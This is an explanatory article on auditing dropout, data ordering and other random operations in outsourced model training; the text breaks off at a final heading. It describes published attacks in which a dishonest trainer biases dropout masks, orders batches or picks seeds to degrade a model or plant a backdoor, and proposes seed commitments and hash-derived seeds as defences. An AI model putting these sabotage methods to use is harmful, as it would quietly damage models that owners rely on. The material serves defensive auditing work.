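# Auditing dropout and other random operations in outsourced model training

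## How randomness enters training and what outsourcing hides

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that control how it turns an input into an output, until it does a task well on a set of examples. Training uses random numbers almost throughout. They determine the starting weights, the order of the examples and, in a common technique called dropout, which parts of the network are switched off at each step. Many organisations send their training code and data to a cloud provider, which runs the job and returns a finished model with some logs.

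If a provider gets a matrix multiplication wrong, anyone with the same inputs can redo it and show the error. Random choices can't be checked this way. A provider that picks its random numbers to harm the model returns one that is slightly worse than the customer hoped, or worse on one kind of input, but honest training sometimes does that too. The provider can therefore blame chance, an excuse that Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025) call "Just Bad Luck" in *Verifiable Dropout*. Honest results do vary. When Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) trained the same image classifier honestly five times for *Dropout Attacks*, its accuracy averaged 60.9%, and the best run reached 61.9%. A customer who receives a model with 60% accuracy cannot tell from that figure whether the provider interfered.

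### Who sees what

The *model owner* specifies the training, pays for it and receives the model. The *trainer* is the outside party that runs the job on its own machines. Papers also call it the provider, server or prover. The *auditor*, which cryptographers would call the verifier, checks the trainer's work on the owner's behalf. An owner with enough expertise can be its own auditor.

The trainer can see the data, the code, the weights after every step and each random number the program uses. The owner knows only what it sent and what came back, which according to Lee and colleagues may be just a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and logs. Yuan and colleagues imagine a more careful owner, a data scientist at a social media company who logs the inputs and outputs of each core operation and then tests the finished model on fresh images. All her checks pass, but the model still lets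 inappropriate pictures through because she logged nothing about how the trainer made its random choices. An auditor sees whatever the trainer agreed in advance to hand over, or can be made to hand over afterwards, so what the auditor can check depends largely on what the owner asked for before the job began.

"Trainer" also covers people the company may not know about. Yuan and colleagues' possible attackers include rogue employees and outsiders who plant a corrupted software library. They also point out that a faulty dropout implementation would do the same damage by accident.

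### A training step, and dropout

At each training step, the program takes a small group of examples, called a *mini-batch* or batch, runs them through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through all the training examples is an *epoch*. The network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit produces one number, its activation, for each example, so a layer of M units produces a table of N × M activations for a batch of N examples.

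A network with many weights can overfit a small training set, fitting it almost perfectly but doing badly on new data. Dropout is a remedy for this. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, attributed overfitting to units that are useful only in combination with particular other units. They omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time the network processed a training example, so that no unit could depend on another being present. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network of this type had been 160 errors, and dropout reduced this to about 130.

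In its present form the operation takes an activation x and a *dropout rate* r and returns

y = 0 with probability r, and y = x / (1 − r) otherwise.

Dividing by 1 − r keeps a unit's expected output the same. The unit survives with probability 1 − r, so its expected output is (1 − r) × x / (1 − r) = x, and the program can switch dropout off after training without changing anything else. Hinton and colleagues got the same balance by halving the weights at test time. *Dropout* in PyTorch, one of the most widely used training frameworks, does the scaling during training and uses r = 0.5 by default.

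Suppose four units have activations 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, with r = 0.5, so that each surviving activation is doubled. The *dropout mask* is an array with a 0 for each dropped unit and a 1 for each surviving unit. The mask 1, 0, 0, 1 gives outputs of 4.0, 0, 0 and 6.0, while the mask 0, 1, 1, 0 gives 0, 1.0, 2.0 and 0. The weights that feed a dropped unit get no update from that example, so the mask determines which parts of the network learn from which examples.

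Real masks are much larger. In a job like the one Yuan and colleagues ran on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes, the owner keeps a tenth of the 50,000 training images for validation and trains on the other 45,000 in batches of 128 for 20 epochs. The network is a variant of VGG-16, an image classifier introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). In the standard design, the two widest fully connected layers have 4,096 units each and a dropout rate of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues modified the network, so the width of 4,096 used here for the audited layer is an assumption. Each epoch takes 352 steps, the last with only 72 images, for a total of 7,040 steps. At each full step, the layer needs a mask of 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 entries. Over the whole run, it needs about 3.7 billion random decisions, none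 of which are visible in the finished model.

### The other random operations

Dropout is one of several places where chance enters. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed the rest, and the main ones are these:

| Operation | What the random numbers decide | Usual distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | Which examples go to training, validation and testing | Uniform random permutation |
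| Batch selection | Which examples each step uses | Uniform |
| Augmentation | How to crop, flip, recolour or blur an image | Uniform |
| Initial weights | The starting value of each weight | Normal or uniform, often scaled to the layer's size |
| Dropout | Which units to switch off | Each unit independently, with probability r |
| Privacy noise | What to add to the updates so that nobody can recover individual examples from them | Normal (Gaussian) or Laplace |

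A single training job often combines most of these random operations. Simonyan and Zisserman drew initial weights from a normal distribution, took a random crop from each image at every step, randomly flipped and recoloured the crops, and used dropout. They also warned that bad initial weights can stall learning in a deep network, so an unlucky draw, or a deliberately chosen one, can affect training. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tests one form of augmentation for text, in which the program re-splits a document into word fragments each time the document is reused, skipping each merge of smaller fragments into a larger one with probability 0.05. The technique is called BPE-dropout, though it doesn't switch off any units.

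Privacy noise has to stay secret because anyone who knows it can subtract it. For every other operation in the table, an owner could in principle let an auditor see the random numbers.

### Seeds and generators

Hardly any of these numbers come from physical randomness. Prabhu and colleagues explain that thermal noise and clock jitter are too slow a source for most applications. Training programs therefore use a pseudorandom number generator, or *generator* for short. This algorithm takes a starting value, the *seed*, and uses deterministic arithmetic to compute from it a long sequence of numbers that look random.

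The program makes a dropout mask by converting each output in the sequence to a fraction between 0 and 1 and comparing it with r. If the next four fractions are 0.71, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.93, and the rule is to drop a unit when its fraction is below 0.5, the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1, as in the four-unit example. Restarting the generator from the same seed produces the same fractions and therefore the same mask. Other operations convert the outputs differently, into a shuffled order or a draw from a normal distribution, but anyone who has the seed and knows the program can compute the initial weights, the batch order and every dropout mask of the run.

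Researchers often fix the random seed to make experiments comparable. *Loop Dropout* (2026), a study of a dropout variant for language models that pass data repeatedly through the same layers, sets the seed before creating the new weights in several of its comparisons, so that the runs begin from identical weights and see the data in the same order. Any remaining difference then comes from the method. An agreed seed also lets an auditor check by computer whether a mask is exactly the one the seed produces, instead of having to judge whether the mask was random.

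To reproduce the dropout masks, an auditor needs the seed, the generator the trainer used, and the order in which the program drew from it. Generators differ between frameworks, and even between a CPU and a GPU in the same framework. Order matters because each draw advances the generator, so one extra draw early in the program changes all the later masks.

### Three things that "non-deterministic" can mean

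Papers on outsourced training often describe training as non-deterministic, and the word covers three things that call for different checks.

Randomness in training most often refers to the numbers a generator draws. These numbers vary from run to run only because the seed does. Anyone who knows the seed can predict them, so a trainer has no excuse for using different ones.

Randomness can also refer to the choice of the seed. Somebody, or some program, has to pick the starting value, and no later calculation can show why they picked it. In *seed picking*, a trainer runs the job under many seeds and delivers the result that suits it. Every mask in the delivered run is still exactly what the generator produces. If a defect appears by chance in one honest run out of a hundred, a trainer who tries 300 seeds has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Having to pay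 for up to 300 training runs is a real deterrent for a large model but hardly one for a small model. Reproducing the masks from the seed does not expose seed picking, so before training starts, the owner has to control how the seed is chosen.

Finally, *hardware nondeterminism* can give two runs with the same seed, data and code slightly different weights, because processors round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) page distinguishes random number generation from algorithms that return different results for identical inputs, which have separate settings. PyTorch guarantees the same series of random numbers from the same seed in the same environment, provided that the user has removed all other sources of variation. It does not guarantee identical results across software releases, or between a CPU and a GPU.

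Separating seeded randomness from rounding error helps the auditor check dropout. An ordinary dropout mask depends on the seed and the order of the draws, not on the activations, so rounding errors don't change it. Two honest runs on the same kind of machine, with the same software and seed, may therefore differ in the last digits of their weights but use the same masks at every step. This means a trainer can attribute a small difference in the weights to hardware rounding, but can't explain a mismatched mask that way.

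### Why correct-looking outputs prove little

Without the seed, an auditor can still see a dropout layer's inputs and outputs. Yuan and colleagues observe that in a legitimate layer, the share of outputs that are zero is close to the dropout rate r, and every other output equals its input divided by 1 − r. The auditor can check both rules, but neither tests the assumption that the program chose the zeros at random.

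The four-unit example shows the gap. The mask 0, 1, 1, 0 drops the units with activations 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest. Half the outputs are zero and the other two are exactly double their inputs, so both rules hold. The mask may be an honest draw, or it may come from a trainer who always drops the strongest units, as one published attack does. At r = 0.5, each of the 16 possible masks for four units has probability 1/16, so this mask is no less likely than any other. In the CIFAR-100 job, a trainer could blank out the first 64 images of each batch and leave the other 64 whole. The mask would have exactly 262,144 zeros, the expected number, and would be as probable as any other individual mask.

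An owner can detect a dishonest trainer by finding a pattern in the dropout masks, such as masks that track the images' labels or the size of the activations, or that repeat from step to step. This requires the masks themselves, which owners do not normally keep. Yuan and colleagues consider it too burdensome to record every dropped unit. That seems too pessimistic for a job of this size, since at one bit per entry the example layer needs about 66 kilobytes a step and some 460 megabytes for the whole run. The objection is stronger for a large model with dropout in dozens of layers. Storing the masks also does not prevent a trainer who writes the record from falsifying it.

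Testing the finished model on new data is worth doing and will catch gross damage. But it measures only the result, and the trainer will blame any shortfall on bad luck.

### Where dropout is in use today

This matters only for jobs that use dropout, and the largest models mostly seem to have given it up in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, all used a rate of 0.1. By the time *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reviewed the practice, developers of large language models were omitting dropout because they reasoned that a model that sees each text only once has little chance to overfit. Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning by training models of up to 1.4 billion parameters (weights) with rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The models without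 dropout were better at predicting text and at tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the results worse. Their largest model is small by current standards, but the findings agree with what developers were already doing.

The case against dropout weakens when a model sees its data many times. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, found dropout still effective for language models under 100 million parameters that overfit small datasets. Repetition may become more common in large models too, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that repeated passes over a fixed set of text eventually cause overfitting and that the best remedy included weight decay 30 times stronger than usual. Weight decay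 shrinks the weights slightly at each step and uses no random numbers, so regularisation (measures against overfitting) could return without dropout. Some researchers are trying dropout anyway. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes continued pretraining runs of a one-billion-parameter model with dropout rates of 0.02 and 0.05, and *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) proposes a variant for scarce specialist text.

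An owner is more likely to encounter dropout in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task, because the datasets are small and the program often goes through them several times. Liu and colleagues themselves kept dropout on when they fine-tuned. A popular method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices, called an *adapter*, beside them. Dropout rates for adapters vary widely. The training library Oumi sets the rate to 0 by default, as does *LoRAConfig*, which holds the adapter settings in ServiceNow's Fast-LLM library. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) uses 0.1. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) cites earlier advice of 0.1 for language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.05 for larger ones, then chooses 0.5 for a brainwave model with 5.8 million. *A Language-Guided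 Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (2026) treats the rate as a setting to tune, with higher values for small datasets and large adapters.

An owner who rents a fine-tuning service should look up the dropout rate in the job's settings before planning an audit. If the rate is 0, there are no dropout masks to check, but a random number generator still determines the batch order and, in the common LoRA set-up, the starting values of one of the adapter's two matrices.

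## What a dishonest trainer can gain by choosing the random numbers

A trainer who controls only the dropout masks can stop a network from learning, remove one class from its answers, or make it choose one class far too often while its overall accuracy stays normal. Yuan and colleagues did all of this to small image classifiers in *Dropout Attacks*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Other researchers have done comparable damage by choosing the order of the training data. The experiments cover a narrower range of training jobs than the headline figures suggest, so some of the results may not carry over to an owner's model.

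### What the attacker may change

The attacker in *Dropout Attacks* can choose which units each dropout mask switches off, but cannot tamper with the data, the labels, the weights or any other operation. The share of zeros and the scaling of the surviving outputs must also look normal, because these are the two properties an auditor can check from a layer's inputs and outputs.

A trainer who runs the whole job could edit the weights directly. Yuan and colleagues give three reasons for tampering with dropout instead. A rogue employee, or an outsider who plants a corrupted library, is less likely to be caught changing one random operation than rewriting the training program. A cloud provider can blame chance for a strange dropout mask but has no innocent explanation for edited weights. Some attackers can't reach anything except the dropout function. In the paper's example, an attacker targets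 a company that trains a malware detector by breaking into the computer of the employee who manages its software libraries. The attacker then swaps in a corrupted dropout function that trains the detector to overlook the attacker's malware.

### Four ways to bias a mask

Yuan and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (colour pictures in 10 classes), and the modified VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. They set the dropout rate to 0.5, attacked only the last dropout layer, and ran each training job five times.

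The first test used the crude mask described earlier, which blanks out the first half of every batch and leaves the other half whole. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy only from 82.8% to 79.4%, probably because the program shuffles the images, so each one lands in the surviving half about every second epoch and the network still learns from all of them. To do serious harm, the mask has to depend on what is in the images.

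The *min activation attack* ranks all the activations in the batch and drops the largest. Yuan and colleagues believe that the most active units carry most of the features that distinguish one class from another. Dropping them forces the network to learn from its weakest signals. In their runs, the error on the validation images never fell from one epoch to the next, and the finished models did about as well as guessing. The attack needs no labels, so a corrupted library could carry it out alone, but it does need a high dropout rate. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.3 and then 0.1, accuracy recovered quickly, although on CIFAR-100 it did so only at 0.1.

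The *sample dropping attack* keeps the network from learning one class. The mask drops every unit for each image of the target class, so the network learns almost nothing from those images. About 13 images in a CIFAR-10 batch of 128 belong to any one class. Dropping all their units uses a tenth of the mask's entries, and dropping 44% of the remaining entries at random brings the total dropped to half. The trained model almost never predicts the target class. A partial version, which dropped 70% to 90% of the units for each target image, did lasting damage on both CIFAR datasets but very little on MNIST, where the network can learn a digit from very little information.

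The subtler *neuron separation attack* reserves a tenth of the layer's units and keeps them switched off for nearly every image. For a few images of the target class, the mask instead leaves the reserved units on and switches the others off. The reserved units therefore train only on that class and never learn to distinguish it from the others. When the program switches dropout off after training, they push every image's score slightly towards the target class. The other 90% of the units, trained normally, mostly outweigh them, so the model still works but picks the target class too often. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the reserved units received only about six images in the whole run. Yuan and colleagues could also make the model overlook a class by training the reserved units on every class except that one, which cut that class's recall on CIFAR-10 by 50%.

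A *blind* version of the attack doesn't need labels. Images of the same class tend to produce similar activations just before the output layer, so the attacker waits for a batch in which at least ten images have activations that cluster together, and uses those images. The attacker can't choose which class they come from.

The table gives the results for the first class in each CIFAR dataset (planes in CIFAR-10 and apples in CIFAR-100). *Recall* is the share of the class's images that the model classifies correctly. *Precision* is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct.

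| Training run | Overall accuracy | Recall of the class | Precision of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, honest | 82.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10, min activation | 10.5% | not reported | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, sample dropping | 74.4% | 0% | undefined (no guesses) |
| CIFAR-10, neuron separation (best run) | 81.3% | 95.0% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100, honest | 60.9% | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100, min activation | 1.0% | not reported | not reported |
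| CIFAR-100, sample dropping | 59.7% | 0% | undefined (no guesses) |
| CIFAR-100, neuron separation (best run) | 61.2% | 98.0% | 47.1% |

### How a normal accuracy figure hides the damage

In the last row of the table, more than half of the model's guesses at "apple" are wrong, yet its overall accuracy is slightly higher than the average for honestly trained models. Both can be true because the CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images, with only 100 for each class.

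| | Honest training | Neuron separation |
|---|---|---|
| Apples the model recognises | 80 | 98 |
| All images it labels "apple" | about 98 | about 208 |
| Other images it wrongly labels "apple" | about 18 | about 110 |

The attack makes the model mislabel about 92 more images as apples and recognise 18 more real apples. If the honest model would have classified all 92 correctly, the net loss is 74 correct answers out of 10,000, or 0.74 percentage points. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a model with 61% accuracy would have misclassified many of them anyway. The best of the five honest runs scored one point above the average, so a change of this size is within the ordinary variation between runs. Sample dropping on CIFAR-100 is hard to detect for the same reason, since a model that misses every apple loses only about 80 correct answers.

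Damage is harder to hide when there are fewer classes. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, and the same calculation gives about 355 more images wrongly labelled as planes and 105 more planes labelled correctly, a loss of up to 2.5 points in overall accuracy. The measured loss was 1.5 points. Hiding the attack would be harder still in Yuan and colleagues' story of a data scientist whose image filter passes inappropriate pictures, because such a filter may have only two classes. Every picture wrongly called harmless is then an inappropriate one that the filter missed, and overall accuracy would conceal the attack only if inappropriate pictures were rare in her test set. In the story she also checks precision and recall, and she should have noticed a fall to anything like 47%. Yuan and colleagues say that the targeted attacks may escape developers who look only at overall accuracy.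 Class-by-class figures take almost no effort to produce, and an owner should always ask for them.

### How well the results hold up

The CIFAR-100 precision result compares averages over five honest runs with a single attacked run, which Yuan and colleagues picked from five because it lost the least overall accuracy. They argue that a real attacker could also train several times and keep the best result. That is true when training takes little compute, and it is a form of seed picking. But it makes the 61.2% figure weak evidence of the attack's average effect on accuracy, and they report no average for this attack on CIFAR-100. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is stronger. In a separate test averaged over five runs, ten images in one of the 12 epochs were enough to lower the class's precision by about 20 points.

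Yuan and colleagues also argue that larger models are more vulnerable. The precision attack barely worked on MNIST (97.9% fell to 95.6%), had more effect on CIFAR-10 and had the most on CIFAR-100. But these three cases can't show that model size was the cause, because the network, the difficulty of the images and the number of classes all changed from one dataset to the next. In the CIFAR-100 runs, the reserved units also received images of the target class at five times the rate.

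Most owners today will use dropout while fine-tuning a language model, and nobody appears to have published a replication of these attacks on transformers (the type of network behind these models) or on adapters. There is reason to expect weaker effects, since adapter dropout rates are often 0.1 or lower, the level at which the networks recovered from the min activation attack. The precision attack reserved a tenth of the units, which at a rate of 0.1 would use up all the units that dropout is allowed to set to zero. *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework* (2024) adds that dropout acts less directly under low-rank adaptation, because the weights next to the dropped positions are frozen and the effect passes through further calculations before reaching any trainable weight.

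None of this rules the attacks out. Some adapters use high dropout rates. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* reports that classification with a rate of 0.5 was at least as good as without dropout, so an owner may have good reason to choose a high rate. And by Yuan and colleagues' reasoning, sample dropping works whenever the target class makes up a smaller share of the data than the dropout rate, so a rate of 0.05 would be enough to hide a class that makes up 1% of the examples. Somebody should test this prediction, because owners often care most about rare classes, such as fraud or a particular disease.

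The blind variant has the least evidence, only 12 single runs on CIFAR-10, each attacking in a different epoch. Precision fell by 3 to 47 points in 11 of them. In the other run, the model became biased towards the second most common class in the cluster. Accuracy averaged 78.6% across the 12 runs, against 82.8% for honest training, so this variant is much easier to notice than the version with labels. Yuan and colleagues write that the blind attack has to finish within one batch, but they don't make clear whether the reserved units stay switched off in all the other batches. If they do, nearly every mask in the run is biased and an auditor could catch the attack at almost any step. If the attacker changes only one batch out of thousands, an auditor who samples a few steps will probably miss it, though ten images seem unlikely to leave a lasting bias in units that otherwise train normally.

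Yuan and colleagues report no case of anyone manipulating dropout outside a laboratory. The nearest events they cite are a malicious package that got into PyTorch's dependencies and a 2019 lawsuit in which a start-up accused Tencent Cloud of degrading its model, an accusation Tencent denied. They also concede that their implementation uses more power than their threat model allows. They replaced PyTorch's dropout layer with their own and passed it the labels, which takes about as much effort as modifying the framework. A cloud provider that already controls the machines could easily do this.

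### Choosing the order of the data

Most training jobs shuffle their data, so attacks on the order of the examples apply more widely than attacks on dropout. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates each update from one batch of examples, which is supposed to be chosen at random. A single batch doesn't represent the whole dataset exactly, but when batches are random, the errors cancel out on average. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) ordered the data so that the errors would not cancel out.

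A little algebra shows where the order comes in. Write gⱼ for the gradient of batch j (the direction in which the error grows fastest) at the starting weights, Hⱼ for the matrix that describes how that gradient changes as the weights move, and η for the step size. After one epoch,

new weights = old weights − η × (sum of all gⱼ) + η² × (sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which batch k came before batch j) + smaller terms.

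Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, and an attacker can arrange them to make it large. Regrouping the individual examples as well can make it larger still, because batches of all-easy or all-hard examples differ much more from one another than random batches do. The network then keeps overfitting to the kind of example it is currently getting. Shumailov and colleagues produced the effect even when fitting a straight line to noisy points. When they sorted the points by error, the line's two parameters swung around the right values and never settled.

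In the main experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker spends the first epoch watching and storing the data. In each later epoch it ranks the examples by a model's current error on them, then feeds them to the target network in a harmful order, for instance from the lowest error to the highest. The experiment assumes an outsider who can't see the target network and has to rank the examples with a smaller stand-in model. A dishonest trainer could rank them with the network itself, but the stand-in worked about as well in their comparison, so the extra access may not add much.

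The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, and a small text classifier trained on AGNews, a collection of news articles. The table shows the range of test accuracy across four harmful orders, with batches of 32.

| Dataset | Honest | Stored batches, reordered | New batches each epoch, reordered | Stored examples, regrouped | New examples each epoch, regrouped |
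|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 89.4–90.3% | 26.1–31.0% | 10.6–35.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 72.4–74.9% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.6–62.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 90.1–91.0% | 56.5–89.2% | 49.7–88.5% |

Regrouping the examples severely reduces the accuracy of image models. The figures for stored examples understate the damage, because each is the best result of its run and came from the first epoch, before the attack began. After that, accuracy stayed close to chance.

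Reordering whole batches does less damage on its own than the losses in the second column. In those runs the attacker also reused the batches from the first epoch, which froze the random crops and rotations that normally vary the pictures. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new batches in every epoch and only reordered them, the accuracy loss was 0.2 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-100, depending on the order. Most of the damage must therefore have come from repeating identical batches of identical pictures. All these figures come from individual runs. Accuracy varied between runs by 1 to 3 points on the image tasks and by about 15 on the text task, so the text results in particular are rough.

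The attack on stored batches can also mislead an owner who receives only the training accuracy, because it makes training appear to have gone unusually well. On CIFAR-10, the attacked networks scored above 99% on their training images, compared with 95.5% for the honestly trained network, but scored at least ten percentage points lower than it on new images.

A trainer doesn't have to do this for the whole job. Shumailov and colleagues manipulated only the tenth epoch and otherwise trained normally. In one variant, accuracy was still about 3 points lower at epoch 100. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports a milder effect when the attacker chose only a short sequence of examples to come first and left the data and labels unchanged. Accuracy was lower over the five epochs tested, but the network still learned.

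Shumailov and colleagues also used genuine data to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They calculated the update that a batch of doctored pictures would produce, then searched the real training images for a batch that produced a similar one. In the most favourable setting, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 gave the attacker's chosen answer 91% of the time when a flag-like pattern was laid over the picture, compared with 11% after honest training and nearly 100% when doctored pictures were put into the training data. With a trigger of nine white lines, the success rate was 34%, and attackers who had to work through a stand-in model did worse with both triggers. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 78.5% with the flag backdoor and 79.6% without it, a difference within the spread of the runs. The attack repeats some examples and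 leaves out others, so a trustworthy record of which examples went into each batch would reveal it.

### Thread scheduling, initial weights and augmentation

Some large jobs split the work among several threads that update the same weights without waiting for one another, so the result depends on the order in which the threads finish. Yuan and colleagues describe a 2020 attack, asynchronous poisoning, in which whoever controls the scheduling delays or advances particular threads to lower the model's accuracy or bias its predictions towards one class. Fixing the seed gives no protection because the seed doesn't determine this order. An owner can avoid the problem by specifying synchronous training, in which each update combines the results from all the threads.

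A dishonest trainer can also manipulate the initial weights. Two units in the same layer that start with identical weights compute the same output and, without dropout, get the same updates, so they never learn different features. Random starting values prevent this. According to Prabhu and colleagues, an attacker who knows something about the network's design but nothing about the data can reduce accuracy or prolong training by altering or shifting the initial weight matrices. A provider that charges by the hour may prolong training solely to earn more.

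Prabhu and colleagues also cite an attack on random augmentation that preserves the model's accuracy but makes it mislabel inputs the attacker chooses. They warn that whoever controls the random split between training and test data can leave out particular examples or whole classes. A trainer who draws the split can therefore influence the test as well as the training. The owner should set aside its own test images before the job starts and never send them to the trainer.

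### What testing the finished model can show

Every attack here changes how the model behaves, so in principle some test would expose each one. Yuan and colleagues agree, but point out that this would require a perfect test set and knowledge of what every measurement should be. An owner who has trained a model only once has no honestly trained copy to compare it with.

In their CIFAR-10 results, the precision of the listed classes ranged from 68.5% to 92.0% under honest training, because some kinds of picture are harder to classify than others. The attack lowered the precision of the plane class from 84.6% to 65.1%. The fault is obvious when the two values are compared, but an owner who sees only the finished model could easily assume that planes are just another difficult class. Backdoors are even harder to detect, because a test can't reveal one unless it happens to include the trigger.

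If the owner finds that the model calls far too many things apples, the cause could be mislabelled fruit in the owner's own training data, a bug in the dropout code or a dishonest trainer. Yuan and colleagues concede that these explanations are hard to tell apart, even with specialised detectors for tampered models. Retraining the model honestly would give the owner a baseline, but the trainer could still blame bad luck. To judge that excuse, the owner would need to know how much the precision of a single class varies between honest runs, and *Dropout Attacks* reports the honest models' class precision only as an average. The masks and the batch order would settle the question, but the finished model contains neither. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend checking the random numbers themselves, using verifiable random functions or secure hardware that signs the numbers.

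## Fixing the source of randomness before training starts

An agreed seed lets an auditor check every dropout mask exactly, but only if the owner and the trainer also agreed before training on how the program turns that seed into masks. Who picks the seed and when also matter.

### Why the same seed can produce different masks

In a PyTorch forum thread, *Even with the same seed, different random numbers are generated*, a user sets the seed to 10 and generates three random numbers. The CPU returns −0.60, −1.01 and −0.30 every time, while the GPU returns −0.10, 1.68 and −0.27. According to Prabhu and colleagues, PyTorch uses different algorithms on the two devices, Mersenne Twister on CPUs and Philox on GPUs. TensorFlow uses Philox on both by default, and JAX uses ThreeFry.

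According to a reply in another thread, *Manual Seed Non-deterministic on Different GPUs*, two GPUs should produce the same numbers if the seed, the PyTorch version and the version of CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs) all match. But the reply's example is a single random number, which is weak evidence that a mask with half a million entries would match, so an owner should specify the GPU model too.

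Most training programs contain several random number generators. PyTorch's documentation recommends seeding Python's and NumPy's generators separately, and notes that some libraries create private NumPy generators that ignore the global seed. The processes that load the data also need seeds. On a machine with several GPUs, PyTorch's ordinary command for seeding a GPU affects only the current one, but another command seeds them all.

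Training a model that is too big for one GPU requires more random number generators. The trainer splits the model across a group of GPUs, and several groups may work on different parts of the batch. Within a group, GPUs that hold the same copy of a layer must use the same dropout mask, while GPUs that hold different slices of it need different masks. AWS Labs therefore tracks two sets of generator states. Dropout uses the first set in the parts of the model that the group doesn't split, and this set is the same for all GPUs in a group but differs between groups. Dropout uses the second set in the split parts. NVIDIA's *core.tensor_parallel.random* has a similar tracker, with two implementations to choose from and a seeding function that can take the GPU's position in the group as an input.

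The masks may therefore change if the trainer uses a different number of GPUs. Similarly, Heat, a library for computing on many processors, by default reproduces a result from the same seed only with the same number of processes.

Saving memory can also change the random draws. Many programs discard some activations and recompute them later, when they calculate the updates. Recomputing a dropout layer means drawing its mask again, but the generator's state has changed by then. By default, PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* saves the generator's state and restores it so that both passes use the same mask. Users can turn this off to save time, but the program may then use two different masks for the same layer in the same step. For models split across GPUs, EPFL LLM's *megatron.core.tensor_parallel.random* extends the function to restore the additional generator states. An owner who doesn't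 specify these settings may wrongly accuse an honest trainer of tampering.

### What to put in the contract

The owner and the trainer can settle these details in six steps:

1. List every random operation in the program, including those in libraries and in the processes that load the data.
2. For each operation, name the generator, the software versions, the type and number of devices, and the rule that turns the generator's output into a mask, a shuffle or a weight. Add a few test values, such as the first ten outputs for seed 1.
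3. Agree on a formula that derives a separate seed for each operation, step, layer and device from one master seed.
4. Exchange hashes of the code, the data in its original order and the starting weights.
5. Only then choose the master seed.
6. Agree on what happens if a run crashes or the owner wants another one.

The test values let both sides confirm that they are running the same generator. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) took the same precaution with a protocol for drawing audit samples. They specified every byte of the encoding and published test values, and an independent implementation gave matching results.

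The formula in step 3 can be a hash:

seed for one mask = H(master seed, "dropout", step, layer, device)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short, random-looking value that changes completely if the input changes at all. Deriving seeds this way saves the auditor a lot of work. In the CIFAR-100 job, the audited layer alone uses about 2.6 billion random numbers before step 5,000. An auditor with only a starting seed would have to account for all of them, but with the formula, the auditor computes one hash and the 524,288 numbers for that step. An extra draw elsewhere in the program also no longer shifts the later masks, and a program that recomputes a layer can derive the same seed again.

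"Device" in the formula should mean the slice of the layer and the part of the batch that a GPU handles, not the physical card. GPUs with the same copy of a layer then get the same mask, and the trainer can replace a broken card without changing anything.

The hashes in step 4 are *commitments*. Once the trainer has sent the owner a file's hash, it cannot replace the file unnoticed, because the new file would have a different hash. The parties have to exchange the hashes before anyone knows the seed. If a shuffle starts with position 31,207, whoever numbers the examples after seeing the shuffle can put any image in that position. A dishonest trainer could use this to produce all the harmful data orders that Shumailov and colleagues tested, even from an honestly chosen seed. Someone who can still edit the code after seeing the seed could also add an unnecessary random draw so that later operations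 get more convenient numbers.

In fine-tuning, most of the starting weights come from an existing model file, which the owner can hash. Any new weights are generated from the seed, so the parties commit to the rule for drawing them. Reinforcement learning is harder to handle because the model generates training data as it goes, so that data can't be hashed beforehand. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) excludes reinforcement learning from its scheme for this reason.

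### What frameworks do by default

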